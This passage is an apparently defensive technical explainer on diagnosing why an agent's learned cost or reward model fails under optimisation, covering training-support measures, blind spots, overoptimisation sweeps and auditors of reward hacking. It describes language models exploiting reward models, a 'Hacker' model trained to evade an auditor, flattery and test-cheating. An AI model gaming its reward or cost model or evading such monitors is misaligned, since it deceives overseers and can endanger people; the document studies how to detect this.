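High disagreement doesn't show that the agent reached a state by luck, because training can move it towards states on which the classifiers disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models ranked a language model's answers less similarly as reinforcement learning went on. The drop was larger when the penalty for departing from the starting policy was weak. Coste and colleagues measured the variance among their five reward models, again with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. The variance grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the language model trained against the mean score, but rose by only about 20 per cent when the reward included a small penalty for variance.

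If a car has learned to produce the exact gap at which its driver classifier errs, the classifier would rate the manoeuvre as safe and most independently trained replicas would flag it. The scores would look identical if an engineer had sampled 100 plans at random and kept the fastest one that the classifier accepted. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer has to compare how often the trained agent and its initial policy perform the manoeuvre.

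## Do the violating states resemble the classifier's training data?

It helps to know whether the violating states lie within the training support, the region of states that the cost model's training data represent well. If a car commits its violations on roads unlike any in the labelled drives, the driver classifier was extrapolating, whereas violations in ordinary traffic are more likely to come from a missing input, a bad label or a chance error. Most experiments on this question involve optimisation with learned models, or reward models, so they apply to constrained agents only by analogy.

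### Measuring training support

One measure is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training states $x_1, \dots, x_N$. A state $x$ lies inside it if some weighted average of training states equals $x$:

$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 .$$

A linear program can check whether such weights exist. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the hull as a trust region, keeping the optimiser inside it because the model's predictions are less reliable outside.

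The hull can contain large empty areas. If half the labelled drives were in city traffic at 30 kilometres an hour and half on motorways at 120, a drive on a rural road at 75 may lie inside the hull even though no labelled drive was near that speed. Maragno and colleagues therefore cluster the data and give each cluster its own hull.

An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a state from others. To build each tree, a program takes a random sample of training states, splits it in two using a random feature and threshold ("is the speed at most 90?"), and repeats this on each part. A few splits are enough to isolate an unusual state, while a state similar to many others needs many. *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues, 2022) used these forests to define trust regions, ruling out any point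 that a tree isolated within five or six splits, about half the average depth for training points.

The engineer can also average the distance from a state to its nearest few training states, after scaling all the features to the same range. Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far a state lies from the average training state $\mu$, and uses the covariance matrix $\mathbf{C}$ to allow for correlations between features:

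$$\Gamma(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \mathbf{C}^{-1} (x-\mu)} .$$

Suppose speed and the gap to the next vehicle have a correlation of 0.9 in the labelled drives, because people leave more room when they drive fast. If both features are normally distributed, 95 per cent of states lie within a Mahalanobis distance of 2.45 from the mean. A state two standard deviations above average on both features has a distance of about 2.1. If the speed is two standard deviations above average but the gap is two below, the distance is about 8.9, although neither value is unusual by itself.

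These measures work poorly on raw camera images, because the same road in sun and in rain differs in almost every pixel. An engineer can instead pass both images through the driver classifier and compare the activations in its last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes predicted cost. Distance then depends on what the classifier has learned to distinguish. But a network that never needed to recognise ambulances may give an ambulance and a white van nearly the same activations, so a scene that is far from the training data in the raw images but close in the activations is worth inspecting.

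### What to compare the violating states with

A large distance is weak evidence by itself, because any policy that improves will move away from the states in the original data. The engineer needs to compare the agent's violating states with its compliant states and with held-out drives. The held-out drives are used to set the cut-off, for example at the distance that 5 per cent of their states exceed. Training states are unsuitable for this because each one is at distance zero from itself.

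| Group of states | Share outside the support if the agent has only drifted | Share outside if the errors are concentrated there |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out drives | 5% | 5% |
| Agent's compliant states | 45% | 12% |
| Agent's violating states | 48% | 60% |

In the middle column of these invented results, nearly half of the violating states lie outside the support of the training data, but so do nearly half of the compliant ones, so distance from the training data doesn't explain the violations. In the last column, most of the states the agent visits lie inside the support, but most of the violating states lie outside it.

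Dangerous states are also rarer than safe ones in most recorded drives, so they may lie outside the support simply because they are dangerous. To account for this, the engineer can divide the violating states into those the driver classifier flagged and those it missed. If 60 per cent of the missed states and 58 per cent of the flagged states lie outside the support, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the misses. Any margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole episodes, not single steps.

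### Keeping an optimiser within the data

A more direct test is to keep the optimiser within the training support and see what changes. Shi and colleagues fitted linear regressions, random forests and neural networks to noisy samples from seven mathematical functions with known minima. An optimiser then searched for the point with the lowest prediction, either freely or within a trust region. The learned models predicted the objective, not a constraint, so results on the 210 problems show how good the solutions were but not whether they were truly feasible.

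| Trust region | Share of the excess over the true minimum that it removed | Reduction in prediction error at the chosen point |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |

With the isolation forest, the solution was truly better than the unconfined one in 194 problems and worse in 15. The convex hull helped less, probably because some of the worst predictions lay inside it. On one function, with a random forest as the model, the hull left the average prediction error unchanged at 598, while the isolation forest reduced it to 52.

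Shi and colleagues centred each sample on the true minimum, which favoured confinement. When they repeated the experiment without the points closest to the minimum, the isolation forest still gave the best average outcome in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, but the remaining data still surrounded the minimum. If a car's best safe route lay outside the labelled drives, confinement would rule it out.

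In *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026) compared a learned constraint with the true one. In their synthetic problem, a decision is feasible if a function $g$ is zero or less, and the optimiser has only 100 noisy measurements of $g$. A single polynomial fitted to all the data led the optimiser to a decision where $g$ was about 32,293. Their method repeatedly fits a new polynomial to the 30 to 78 data points nearest the current decision and keeps the next decision inside the convex hull of those points.

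Of the 30 decisions this produced, six satisfied the true constraint and another 11 missed it by less than 1. A few missed it by far more despite lying inside the hull. In the worst case, the local model predicted −0.002 and the true value was 974. In all six cases where $g$ exceeded 10, the local model had also made large errors on nearby held-out points. Local accuracy was therefore a better warning than position relative to the hull. The experiment can't show how much the hull contributed, because Öztekin and colleagues introduced it together with the local models.

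An engineer could run the same kind of test on a constrained agent by penalising it for leaving the training support. If violations fell, states outside the support probably contributed to them. The reason would remain unclear, though, because the penalty also leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from, which weakens the optimizer's curse.

### Blind spots in familiar states

A blind spot can lie in the middle of the training data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues define the term without any reference to distance. In their setting, the agent perceives a simplified state $s_{\text{sim}}$, which may correspond to many real states $s_{\text{real}}$. The simplified state is a blind spot if the agent's action there, $\pi(s_{\text{sim}})$, is unacceptable in at least one of them:

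$$\exists\, s_{\text{real}} \ \text{such that}\ A\big(s_{\text{real}}, \pi(s_{\text{sim}})\big) = 1 ,$$

where $A$ is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 for an acceptable one. They consider anomaly detection related but not directly applicable, because blind spots are not rare instances.

If a cost model's inputs omit ambulances, every measure of support computed from those inputs gives a street the same score whether or not an ambulance is there. The engineer can sometimes avoid this problem by measuring support with data the classifier doesn't receive, such as sound recordings that would pick up a siren.

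### Separating blind spots from noisy labels

Ramakrishnan and colleagues look for blind spots in an overseer's labels instead. These labels are noisy, but the noise is in the feedback and doesn't come from retraining a model. One source is the missing feature itself, because a single simplified state can receive both "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels. Another arises when the overseer only demonstrates the task, because a difference between the overseer's action and the agent's then counts as a sign of error, although both actions may be fine.

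They combine the labels with the Dawid–Skene algorithm. It starts from the average label of each state and estimates how often safe states and blind spots receive each kind of label. It then uses these rates to re-estimate which states are blind spots, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Suppose it estimates that 10 per cent of states are blind spots, and that blind spots receive an "unacceptable" label 20 per cent of the time and safe states 2 per cent of the time. A state with two such labels out of ten then has a 69 per cent chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe.

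A random forest then predicts blind spots in states without labels. The researchers tested this in a game where the agent catches falling fruit but can't tell good fruit from bad. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a predictor finds every blind spot and raises no false alarms. With labels on randomly chosen states and an overseer who accepted only the best action, the score was at least 0.99. With labels from demonstrations, or from an overseer who corrected the agent as it played, the score was between 0.45 and 0.49.

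The source of the labels mattered even more when the overseer objected only to serious mistakes. On states that the feedback covered, the score was 0.64 with corrections but 0.08 with demonstrations that the overseer reviewed afterwards. An expert player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained no labels from the states where the agent went wrong. In a second game, the agent asked for help whenever the model predicted a blind spot. Its average reward was −316 without help and −125 with a model trained on corrections, but −373 with one trained on reviewed demonstrations. Labels from a careful human driver could leave a cost model's blind spots undetected in the same way.

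In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) estimate blind spots and random slips together. They assume that an actor, which can be a program or a person, can't perceive certain features. With probability $1-\eta$ it takes the best action for the situation it believes it is in, and with probability $\eta$ it acts at random. An observer who knows the full situation uses Bayes' rule to find the unseen features and the value of $\eta$ that best explain the actions. Mistakes suggest a blind spot if they follow one feature and noise if they are scattered.

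In a grid world, a colour-blind program had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, and it acted at random 10 per cent of the time. After 100 observations, the model assigned 70 per cent probability to the correct answer, that the program saw position but not colour. Its estimate of the noise was much worse, with 40 per cent as the most likely value. Including a noise term still helped, because when the program acted at random 30 per cent of the time and the researchers fixed $\eta$ at 1 per cent, the model attributed the random actions to extra blind spots that the program did not have.

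The researchers also asked people to cook dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where salt and sugar looked the same. About 24 per cent of actions were wrong, including 7 percentage points from confusing the two. The model identified exactly the right pair of unseen ingredients for about 30 per cent of participants, compared with 0.2 per cent by guessing. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues acknowledge that when the data are very noisy, either a blind spot with little noise or a lot of noise with no blind spot can explain the same mistakes.

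Their noise term describes slips in behaviour, whereas a cost model is a fixed function, so the method would need adapting, but the comparison is easy to copy. If the driver classifier misses 80 per cent of the unsafe steps near emergency vehicles and only 5 per cent of the others, a missing input is a likely cause.

### What sparse data do to both kinds of error

A violating state outside the support doesn't settle the question either, because sparse data increase noise as well as shared error. Suppose a cost model is a straight line fitted to $n$ labelled examples, where $z$ is speed in standard deviations from the average and the labels scatter around the true cost with a standard deviation of 1. Across retrainings, the prediction at speed $z$ varies with a standard deviation of about

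$$\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2}{n}} .$$

With 100 examples, the noise is 0.10 at the average speed and 0.51 at five standard deviations above it. If the true cost is $0.1z^2$ and speeds are normally distributed, the best straight line is flat at 0.1, so every retrained model will underestimate the cost at $z = 5$ by about 2.4. With only ten examples, the noise at that speed rises to about 1.6, while the shared error stays at 2.4. A large distance from the data is therefore a sign that both errors may be large, but it can't be used to tell them apart.

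### Looking for exploitation in a model's activations

A learned model's activations can contain signs of exploitation that its final score does not. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* to detect when a language model exploits its reward model. They trained a classifier, the Auditor, on the reward model's last hidden layer. They got examples of exploitation by training a second language model, the Hacker, to earn high rewards without alerting the Auditor.

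Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good, so the researchers need a way to pick out likely exploits. They compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G ,$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer's reward exceeds that of an answer people preferred. $C$ measures whether its activations differ from those of a rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer's do. A high $S$ means that the answer earned an unusually high reward in a way that doesn't resemble what people liked.

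They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, so the reward was almost useless for telling them apart. The Auditor's average estimate of the probability that an answer was genuine was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. GPT-4, which saw only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34.

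Language models trained with the Auditor's guidance also exploited their reward model less than those trained with a method based on disagreement between reward models. For one language model, the rate of flattering agreement was 11.2 percentage points lower, and the rate of cheating on programming tests was 18.0 points lower. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to exploits within the training distribution, which disagreement can't reveal if the reward models share the same biases.

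An engineer could train a similar auditor on a cost model, using steps with low predicted cost and trusted labels of safe or unsafe. The auditor would not show whether another cost model would make the same errors, because it would learn from exploits of one frozen model. It also couldn't detect the ambulance, since identical inputs produce identical activations. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss failures caused by faults in the human preference data. When an Auditor was trained on cheating in code and tested on another kind of exploit, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55 to 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

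### Distance and density in high dimensions

Measures of support become less useful as the number of features grows. A new state with 100 independent, normally distributed features lies about 10 standard deviations from the average state. Measured in the same direction, the furthest of a million training states lies only about 5 out. Practically every held-out state is therefore outside the convex hull of the training data, even though it comes from the same source. Maragno and colleagues cite evidence that models in high-dimensional spaces usually generalise by extrapolating. They offer an enlarged hull that also admits points within a chosen distance of the original hull.

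Nearest-neighbour distance has a different weakness. It can miss a state that is extreme in only one of many features. With 1,000 such features and 10,000 training states, an ordinary new state is about 41 units from its nearest neighbour, and this distance varies by about 0.6 from one state to another. A car travelling dangerously fast, at five standard deviations above the average speed, but ordinary in every other respect would be only about 0.3 units further away, which is less than the ordinary variation.

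Density estimates can even rank states in the wrong order. A state with average values on all 1,000 features has the highest possible density, yet practically every real state lies about 32 units away from it. A camera image of uniform grey fog could therefore score as more typical than any clear photograph of a road. Real features are correlated, which makes these problems less severe. Measuring distance on a few task-relevant features, or on the classifier's last hidden layer, also helps, as does checking how the measure scores held-out states before using it on the agent.

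### Combining support with replica scores

Distance can't show whether other models share an error, so the engineer needs replica scores as well. The table below applies to states that trusted labels mark as unsafe and the driver classifier rates as safe. Each cell gives the most likely explanation and what to do next. The engineer should count how many missed states fall into each cell, because one agent can have violations in all four cells.

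| | Replicas agree with the driver classifier that the state is safe | Replicas disagree and flag the state as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **On the training support** | A blind spot caused by a missing input or a fault in the labels. Check what the sensors and the labelling instructions leave out. | Noise in the driver classifier. Average several models or add more data of the same kind. |
| **Off the training support** | A blind spot caused by shared extrapolation. Collect and label drives in this region. | Noise that sparse data have made worse. Label drives in this region, and use the spread among replicas as a warning until then. |

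## What happens to true cost when the agent searches harder?

An engineer can vary how hard the agent searches and measure true cost at each level. If the cost model has only simple noise, searching harder for lower predicted cost keeps lowering true cost, although by less than the model predicts. If the search can reach a small set of dangerous plans that the model rates as very safe, true cost may fall at first and then rise. Nearly all published experiments of this kind select or train language models against reward models, so they apply to constrained agents only by analogy.

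### Three measures of search

The simplest search budget is a number of candidates. The engineer samples $n$ plans from the initial policy and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. Researchers call the equivalent for language models, which keeps the answer with the highest predicted reward, best-of-$n$ sampling. For an agent that learns by reinforcement, the budget can be the number of training steps. It can also be the distance between the trained policy $\pi$ and the initial policy $\pi_0$, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

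$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} ,$$

where $x$ runs over the possible plans. Suppose the initial car makes a certain manoeuvre on 1 per cent of drives and the trained car makes it on 50 per cent. If nothing else differs, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as an upper bound on the divergence for best-of-$n$ sampling. The bound is 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in candidates raises it by only 4.5 nats.

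The three measures aren't interchangeable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling for the same change in true reward, and that its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some divergence doesn't affect safety. For example, a car that starts switching between two equally safe lanes diverges from its initial policy without changing its true or modeled cost. Other changes can make the car much more dangerous even though they are small. Step counts are also hard to compare, because one large update can change a policy more than ten small ones. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted true reward against predicted reward, but reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the two rewards and later peaked at a higher true reward.

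An engineer doesn't need a new sample for every value of $n$. If a pool contains $N$ plans ranked from the lowest predicted cost upwards, the plan ranked $i$ wins a random subset of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{N-i}{n-1} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n} .$$

Averaging true cost with these weights gives its expected value for any $n$ up to $N$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used an estimator of this kind. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their plans, so the curve will look smooth even if the pool is too small to give reliable estimates.

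### Noise slows improvement, and a pocket reverses it

Suppose true cost is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a negative cost means safer than average. The model's error is independent of true cost and has standard deviation 0.5. The engineer keeps the plan with the lowest predicted cost.

Now add a pocket. One plan in 1,000 has a predicted cost of −5 and a true cost of +3.

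| Candidates | True cost, noise only | Cost gap, noise only | True cost with the pocket | Cost gap with the pocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.4 | 0.34 | −1.3 | 0.42 |
| 100 | −2.2 | 0.56 | −1.7 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | −2.9 | 0.72 | +0.8 | 5.33 |

With noise alone, the gap widens but the chosen plan keeps getting safer. With the pocket, average true cost reaches its lowest point, about −1.8, at roughly 65 candidates. By 1,000 candidates, the chosen plan is more dangerous on average than one picked at random.

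These averages don't show how much individual searches differ. With 1,000 candidates, 63 per cent of searches return a plan from the pocket, with a true cost of +3, and the rest return plans with an average true cost of −2.9. Hardly any return a plan near the overall mean of +0.8, so the engineer should plot individual results as well as the mean.

The pocket raises the standard deviation of the errors in a random sample only from 0.50 to 0.56, so it is hard to detect there. The reversal doesn't prove that the pocket is a blind spot, so the engineer still needs to score the chosen plans with replica classifiers.

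### The first systematic measurement

Researchers had often seen true performance fall under heavy optimisation, but measuring the effect carefully would have required a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, most of them on 90,000 comparisons. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

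They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and set the initial policy's average true reward to zero. Two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) .$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ determines how strongly the curve bends down, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, it peaks at $d = 2$, or about 150 candidates, and the gain has fallen to zero by $d = 4$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, though its formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

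Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to 1,000 candidates, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the outcome well in an experiment with up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats. They made no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning, although they checked that a curve fitted to small distances extrapolated to larger ones.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the true reward they produced declined less as optimisation continued. Using four times as many distinct comparisons also helped considerably, but training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance.

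Results for a single question can be much less orderly than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy chose "A sponge" from ten candidates, and this answer had a true score of 0.48 from the gold model. With 100 to 1,000 candidates, the proxy chose an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a true score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, and the true score rose to 0.55.

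The researchers took the eventual fall in average true reward as evidence against simple noise. Their argument assumes that errors are independent of true reward and either normally distributed or confined to a narrow range, so another kind of noise could also explain the fall.

Their formula also suggests plotting true cost against $d$ as a simple check. In the noise-only example above, true cost divided by $d$ is −1.16, −1.18 and −1.19 for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, so the plot is almost a straight line. With the pocket, the ratios are −1.12, −0.92 and +0.34, so the plot bends clearly upward before true cost exceeds its starting value.

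This experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so the sweep can't detect where that model departs from what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also warn that their results might not transfer to real human labels because reward models may be substantially correlated with one another.

### What later sweeps found

Coste and colleagues used the same design and described the same rise and fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

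A theorem in the same paper rules out more than one turning point for best-of-$n$ sampling, whatever the true reward. This is too strong unless true reward changes direction at most once as predicted reward increases. Suppose that in the worked example, 1 plan in 100 falls into a dangerous pocket with a predicted cost of −5 and a true cost of +3, and 1 plan in 10,000 belongs to a truly safe group with a predicted cost of −8 and a true cost of −5. The average true cost is about −1.0 with 10 candidates, +2.2 with 1,000 and −5.0 with 100,000. An engineer who sees true cost rise and then fall shouldn't assume that the rise was a measurement error.

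The useful amount of search depends on how much data the model learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They used each proxy to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward at any budget. For the smallest proxy, this peak followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. That proxy's results couldn't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, but the larger proxies' results favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels had no noise. Growth is slow either way, and increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40 per cent.

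Their theory treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain over the initial policy is then at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}} ,$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ is well above $\log(pM)$, more search can't raise the ceiling because the data don't contain enough information to identify better answers. The theory explains a plateau better than a decline. If the proxy gives each answer its average true reward given the data, then the average predicted reward of any policy equals its average true reward, and optimising harder does no harm. A decline therefore requires a proxy whose scores are not the best estimates the data allow.

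One test is to repeat a cost sweep with a driver classifier trained on, say, ten times as many labelled drives. If the upturn in true cost moves to a much larger budget or disappears, sparse data probably caused it. If the upturn stays at the same budget, a missing input or faulty labels become more likely causes.

The classifier should stay frozen within each sweep. Retraining it between rounds of optimisation changes the curve, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicted. If their coefficients stay the same from round to round, covering a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final true reward, but does not recover any reward lost to simple noise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that the decline shrank with each round, although improvements began to level off after three rounds.

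Changing the selection rule can also prevent the reversal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes choosing at random from a fixed top fraction of the candidates, and reports that performance then no longer falls as the number of candidates grows. In the pocket example, choosing at random from the lowest 1 per cent by predicted cost would select a pocket plan about one time in ten, and the average true cost would settle near −1.9 instead of rising to +0.8.

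### When independent noise can reverse the curve

The argument against noise assumed that very large errors are rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine what happens without that assumption. They write predicted reward as $V + X$, where $V$ is true value and $X$ is an independent error. If $X$ has sufficiently heavy tails and $V$ has considerably lighter ones, then

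$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid V + X \ge t] = E[V] .$$

When prediction errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, items with extremely high predicted rewards are no better, on average, than items chosen at random. Such a high prediction almost always comes from one extreme error, which contains no information about true value. Selection can still help at moderate thresholds, so independent noise alone can make the average true value rise and then fall back. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper bound, the average true value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

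Suppose that, instead of having the pocket, the model underestimates a random 1 in 1,000 plans by an extra 10, whatever their true cost. The average true cost is −1.4 with 10 candidates, −2.0 with 100 and −1.2 with 1,000. It rises between 100 and 1,000 candidates even though the errors don't depend on how dangerous a plan is.

When the engineer selects among independently sampled plans by predicted cost alone, error that is independent of true cost can't raise the chosen plan's average true cost above zero, the average for a random plan, because a lower true cost always improves a plan's chance of being chosen. The pocket produced an average of +0.8, so its error must depend on true cost.

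*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the error determines which form holds. The dependence between the error and the goal can matter just as much. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors occur with low values of the goal, so optimisation drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

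Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every true value can make stricter selection pick worse items. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. Among items with a predicted value above 1, true value averages 0.74, but above 3 it averages only 0.34, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre items with large errors. As the threshold keeps rising, the average eventually approaches 1 (the paper says 0), so it never grows without limit.

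Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched adversarially for text that one of the models would score highly. The best result scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats and raise average reward by only about 0.02. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they measured the distribution of rewards rather than errors and used different reward models from the earlier study.

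Sampling error can create dependence too. According to *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024), estimating rewards from limited data can by itself make true reward rise and then fall. Cost models have another source of dependence because a predicted cost can't be negative. A model can therefore underestimate a policy's cost by at most the true cost, which is a limit of 5 for a policy that costs 5 and 80 for one that costs 80. The largest underestimates always occur on dangerous policies, even if they occur on different ones each time the model is retrained.

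### How fast the gap can grow

Light tails put a ceiling on the average cost gap. Afrin and Shihab prove it for judges of language-model answers, and it carries over to costs with the signs reversed. If the errors on $n$ candidates have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$, then

$$E[\text{cost gap of the chosen candidate}] \le b + \sqrt{2v \log n} ,$$

where $b$ is any constant amount by which the model underestimates every candidate. Afrin and Shihab write $K$ for the number of candidates, so in their notation the gap grows at most with $\sqrt{\log K}$.

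To prove this, let $z_i$ be the underestimate for candidate $i$, apart from the constant $b$. The chosen candidate's underestimate can't exceed the largest of them. For any positive $\lambda$, the exponential of the largest $\lambda z_i$ is at most the sum of all the exponentials, and the tail condition limits the average of each one to $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$E\big[\max_i z_i\big] \le \frac{\log n}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2} ,$$

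and $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log n / v}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The candidates' errors don't have to be independent of one another.

In the worked example, $v$ is 0.25 and $b$ is 0. The bound is 1.07 for 10 candidates, 1.52 for 100 and 1.86 for 1,000, while noise alone produced gaps of 0.34, 0.56 and 0.72. The bound is loose because it allows for a search that selects purely for error. The pocket's gap of 1.27 at 100 candidates is within the bound, but its gap of 5.33 at 1,000 is far above it. For light-tailed errors with this variance, the bound would not reach 5 until the search had more than $10^{21}$ candidates.

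The same method also bounds the gap in a single search. If the noise is light-tailed, the plan chosen from 1,000 candidates has at least a 95 per cent chance of having a gap below 2.2, whereas a plan from the pocket has a gap of 8. A single gap that large would be strong evidence against light-tailed noise, provided that the engineer knows $v$. An estimate of $v$ from a few hundred random plans would be reasonable for ordinary errors, but the sample would probably miss the pocket.

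The bound is harder to apply to a trained agent. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that use earlier scores to choose the next candidate, but only if the errors keep the same light tails and zero average given the search history so far. When an agent has learned where its classifier errs, the errors no longer meet this condition.

### Holding predicted cost at the limit

Since a constrained agent searches for reward while its predicted cost stays near the limit, the engineer should vary the search for reward:

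1. Freeze the driver classifier and sample plans from the initial policy.
2. Keep the plans with a predicted cost close to the limit, for example between 24 and 25.
3. From random groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 of these plans, pick the one with the most reward.
4. Measure the true cost of each pick, and repeat on many roads.

At a fixed predicted cost, noise alone also raises true cost as the agent searches harder, so the engineer has to look at how quickly it rises. The middle column below repeats the earlier calculation for a limit of 25. The last column adds a pocket of plans in which the car tailgates an ambulance. These make up one in 1,000 of the plans at the limit, have a true cost of 80, and earn more reward than any others.

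| Candidates predicted at 25 | True cost, noise only | True cost with a rewarding pocket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 31.4 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 35.2 | 63.5 |

With noise alone, the three tenfold increases in candidates add 3.4, 2.2 and 1.6 to true cost, whereas with the pocket, the last two add 6.1 and 25.5. Accelerating growth is the warning sign of a blind spot, although heavy-tailed noise could produce it too.

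This sweep finds errors in the cost model only where exploiting them earns reward. If the model also underestimates the danger of some way of driving slowly, a search for fast routes will miss it. Changing the reward, for example to favour comfort or fuel economy, can lead the search to different errors, so finding none on one task doesn't show that the cost model is reliable for another.

For reinforcement learning, the engineer can train separate agents for different numbers of steps, with several runs at each length. Once predicted cost has settled at 25, reward is a useful common scale for comparing them. If two agents have the same predicted cost but the one with more reward has a much higher true cost, the extra search has probably found errors in the classifier.

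A sweep can also help an engineer choose how much search to allow. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that first trains without a distance penalty to find the predicted reward at which true reward peaks, then uses that value as a limit in later training. An engineer who chooses a search budget this way needs fresh labels to check it. The certificate of Thind and colleagues could be used for this check, because it applies wherever a learned model helps to choose decisions that someone can verify afterwards.

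### Pockets that a small budget misses

If a pocket contains a share $q$ of the candidates, a search of $n$ independent candidates finds it with probability $1 - (1-q)^n$. For a pocket of one in 1,000, that probability is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates and reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000. A sweep that stops at 100 could easily miss the pocket and show true cost still falling.

Repeating a small search makes the pocket easier to detect. Fifty searches of 100 candidates examine 5,000 plans in total, with a 99 per cent chance that at least one search returns a plan from the pocket. On average, about five of the 50 will. In the first worked example, this raises mean true cost only from −2.2 to −1.7, which could be mistaken for noise, but five results at +3 stand out among others near −2.2.

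Random sampling can miss plans that training might find. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that best-of-$n$ sampling searches close to the initial policy, while reinforcement learning builds each change on the last one. Suppose one in a million of the initial policy's plans falls in a blind spot in the cost model. A sample of 1,000 plans would miss the blind spot 99.9 per cent of the time, but an agent could reach it in small steps if each step earned a little more reward. An agent that always ends up there is at least $\log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$ nats from its initial policy, more than twice as far as best-of-1,000 sampling.

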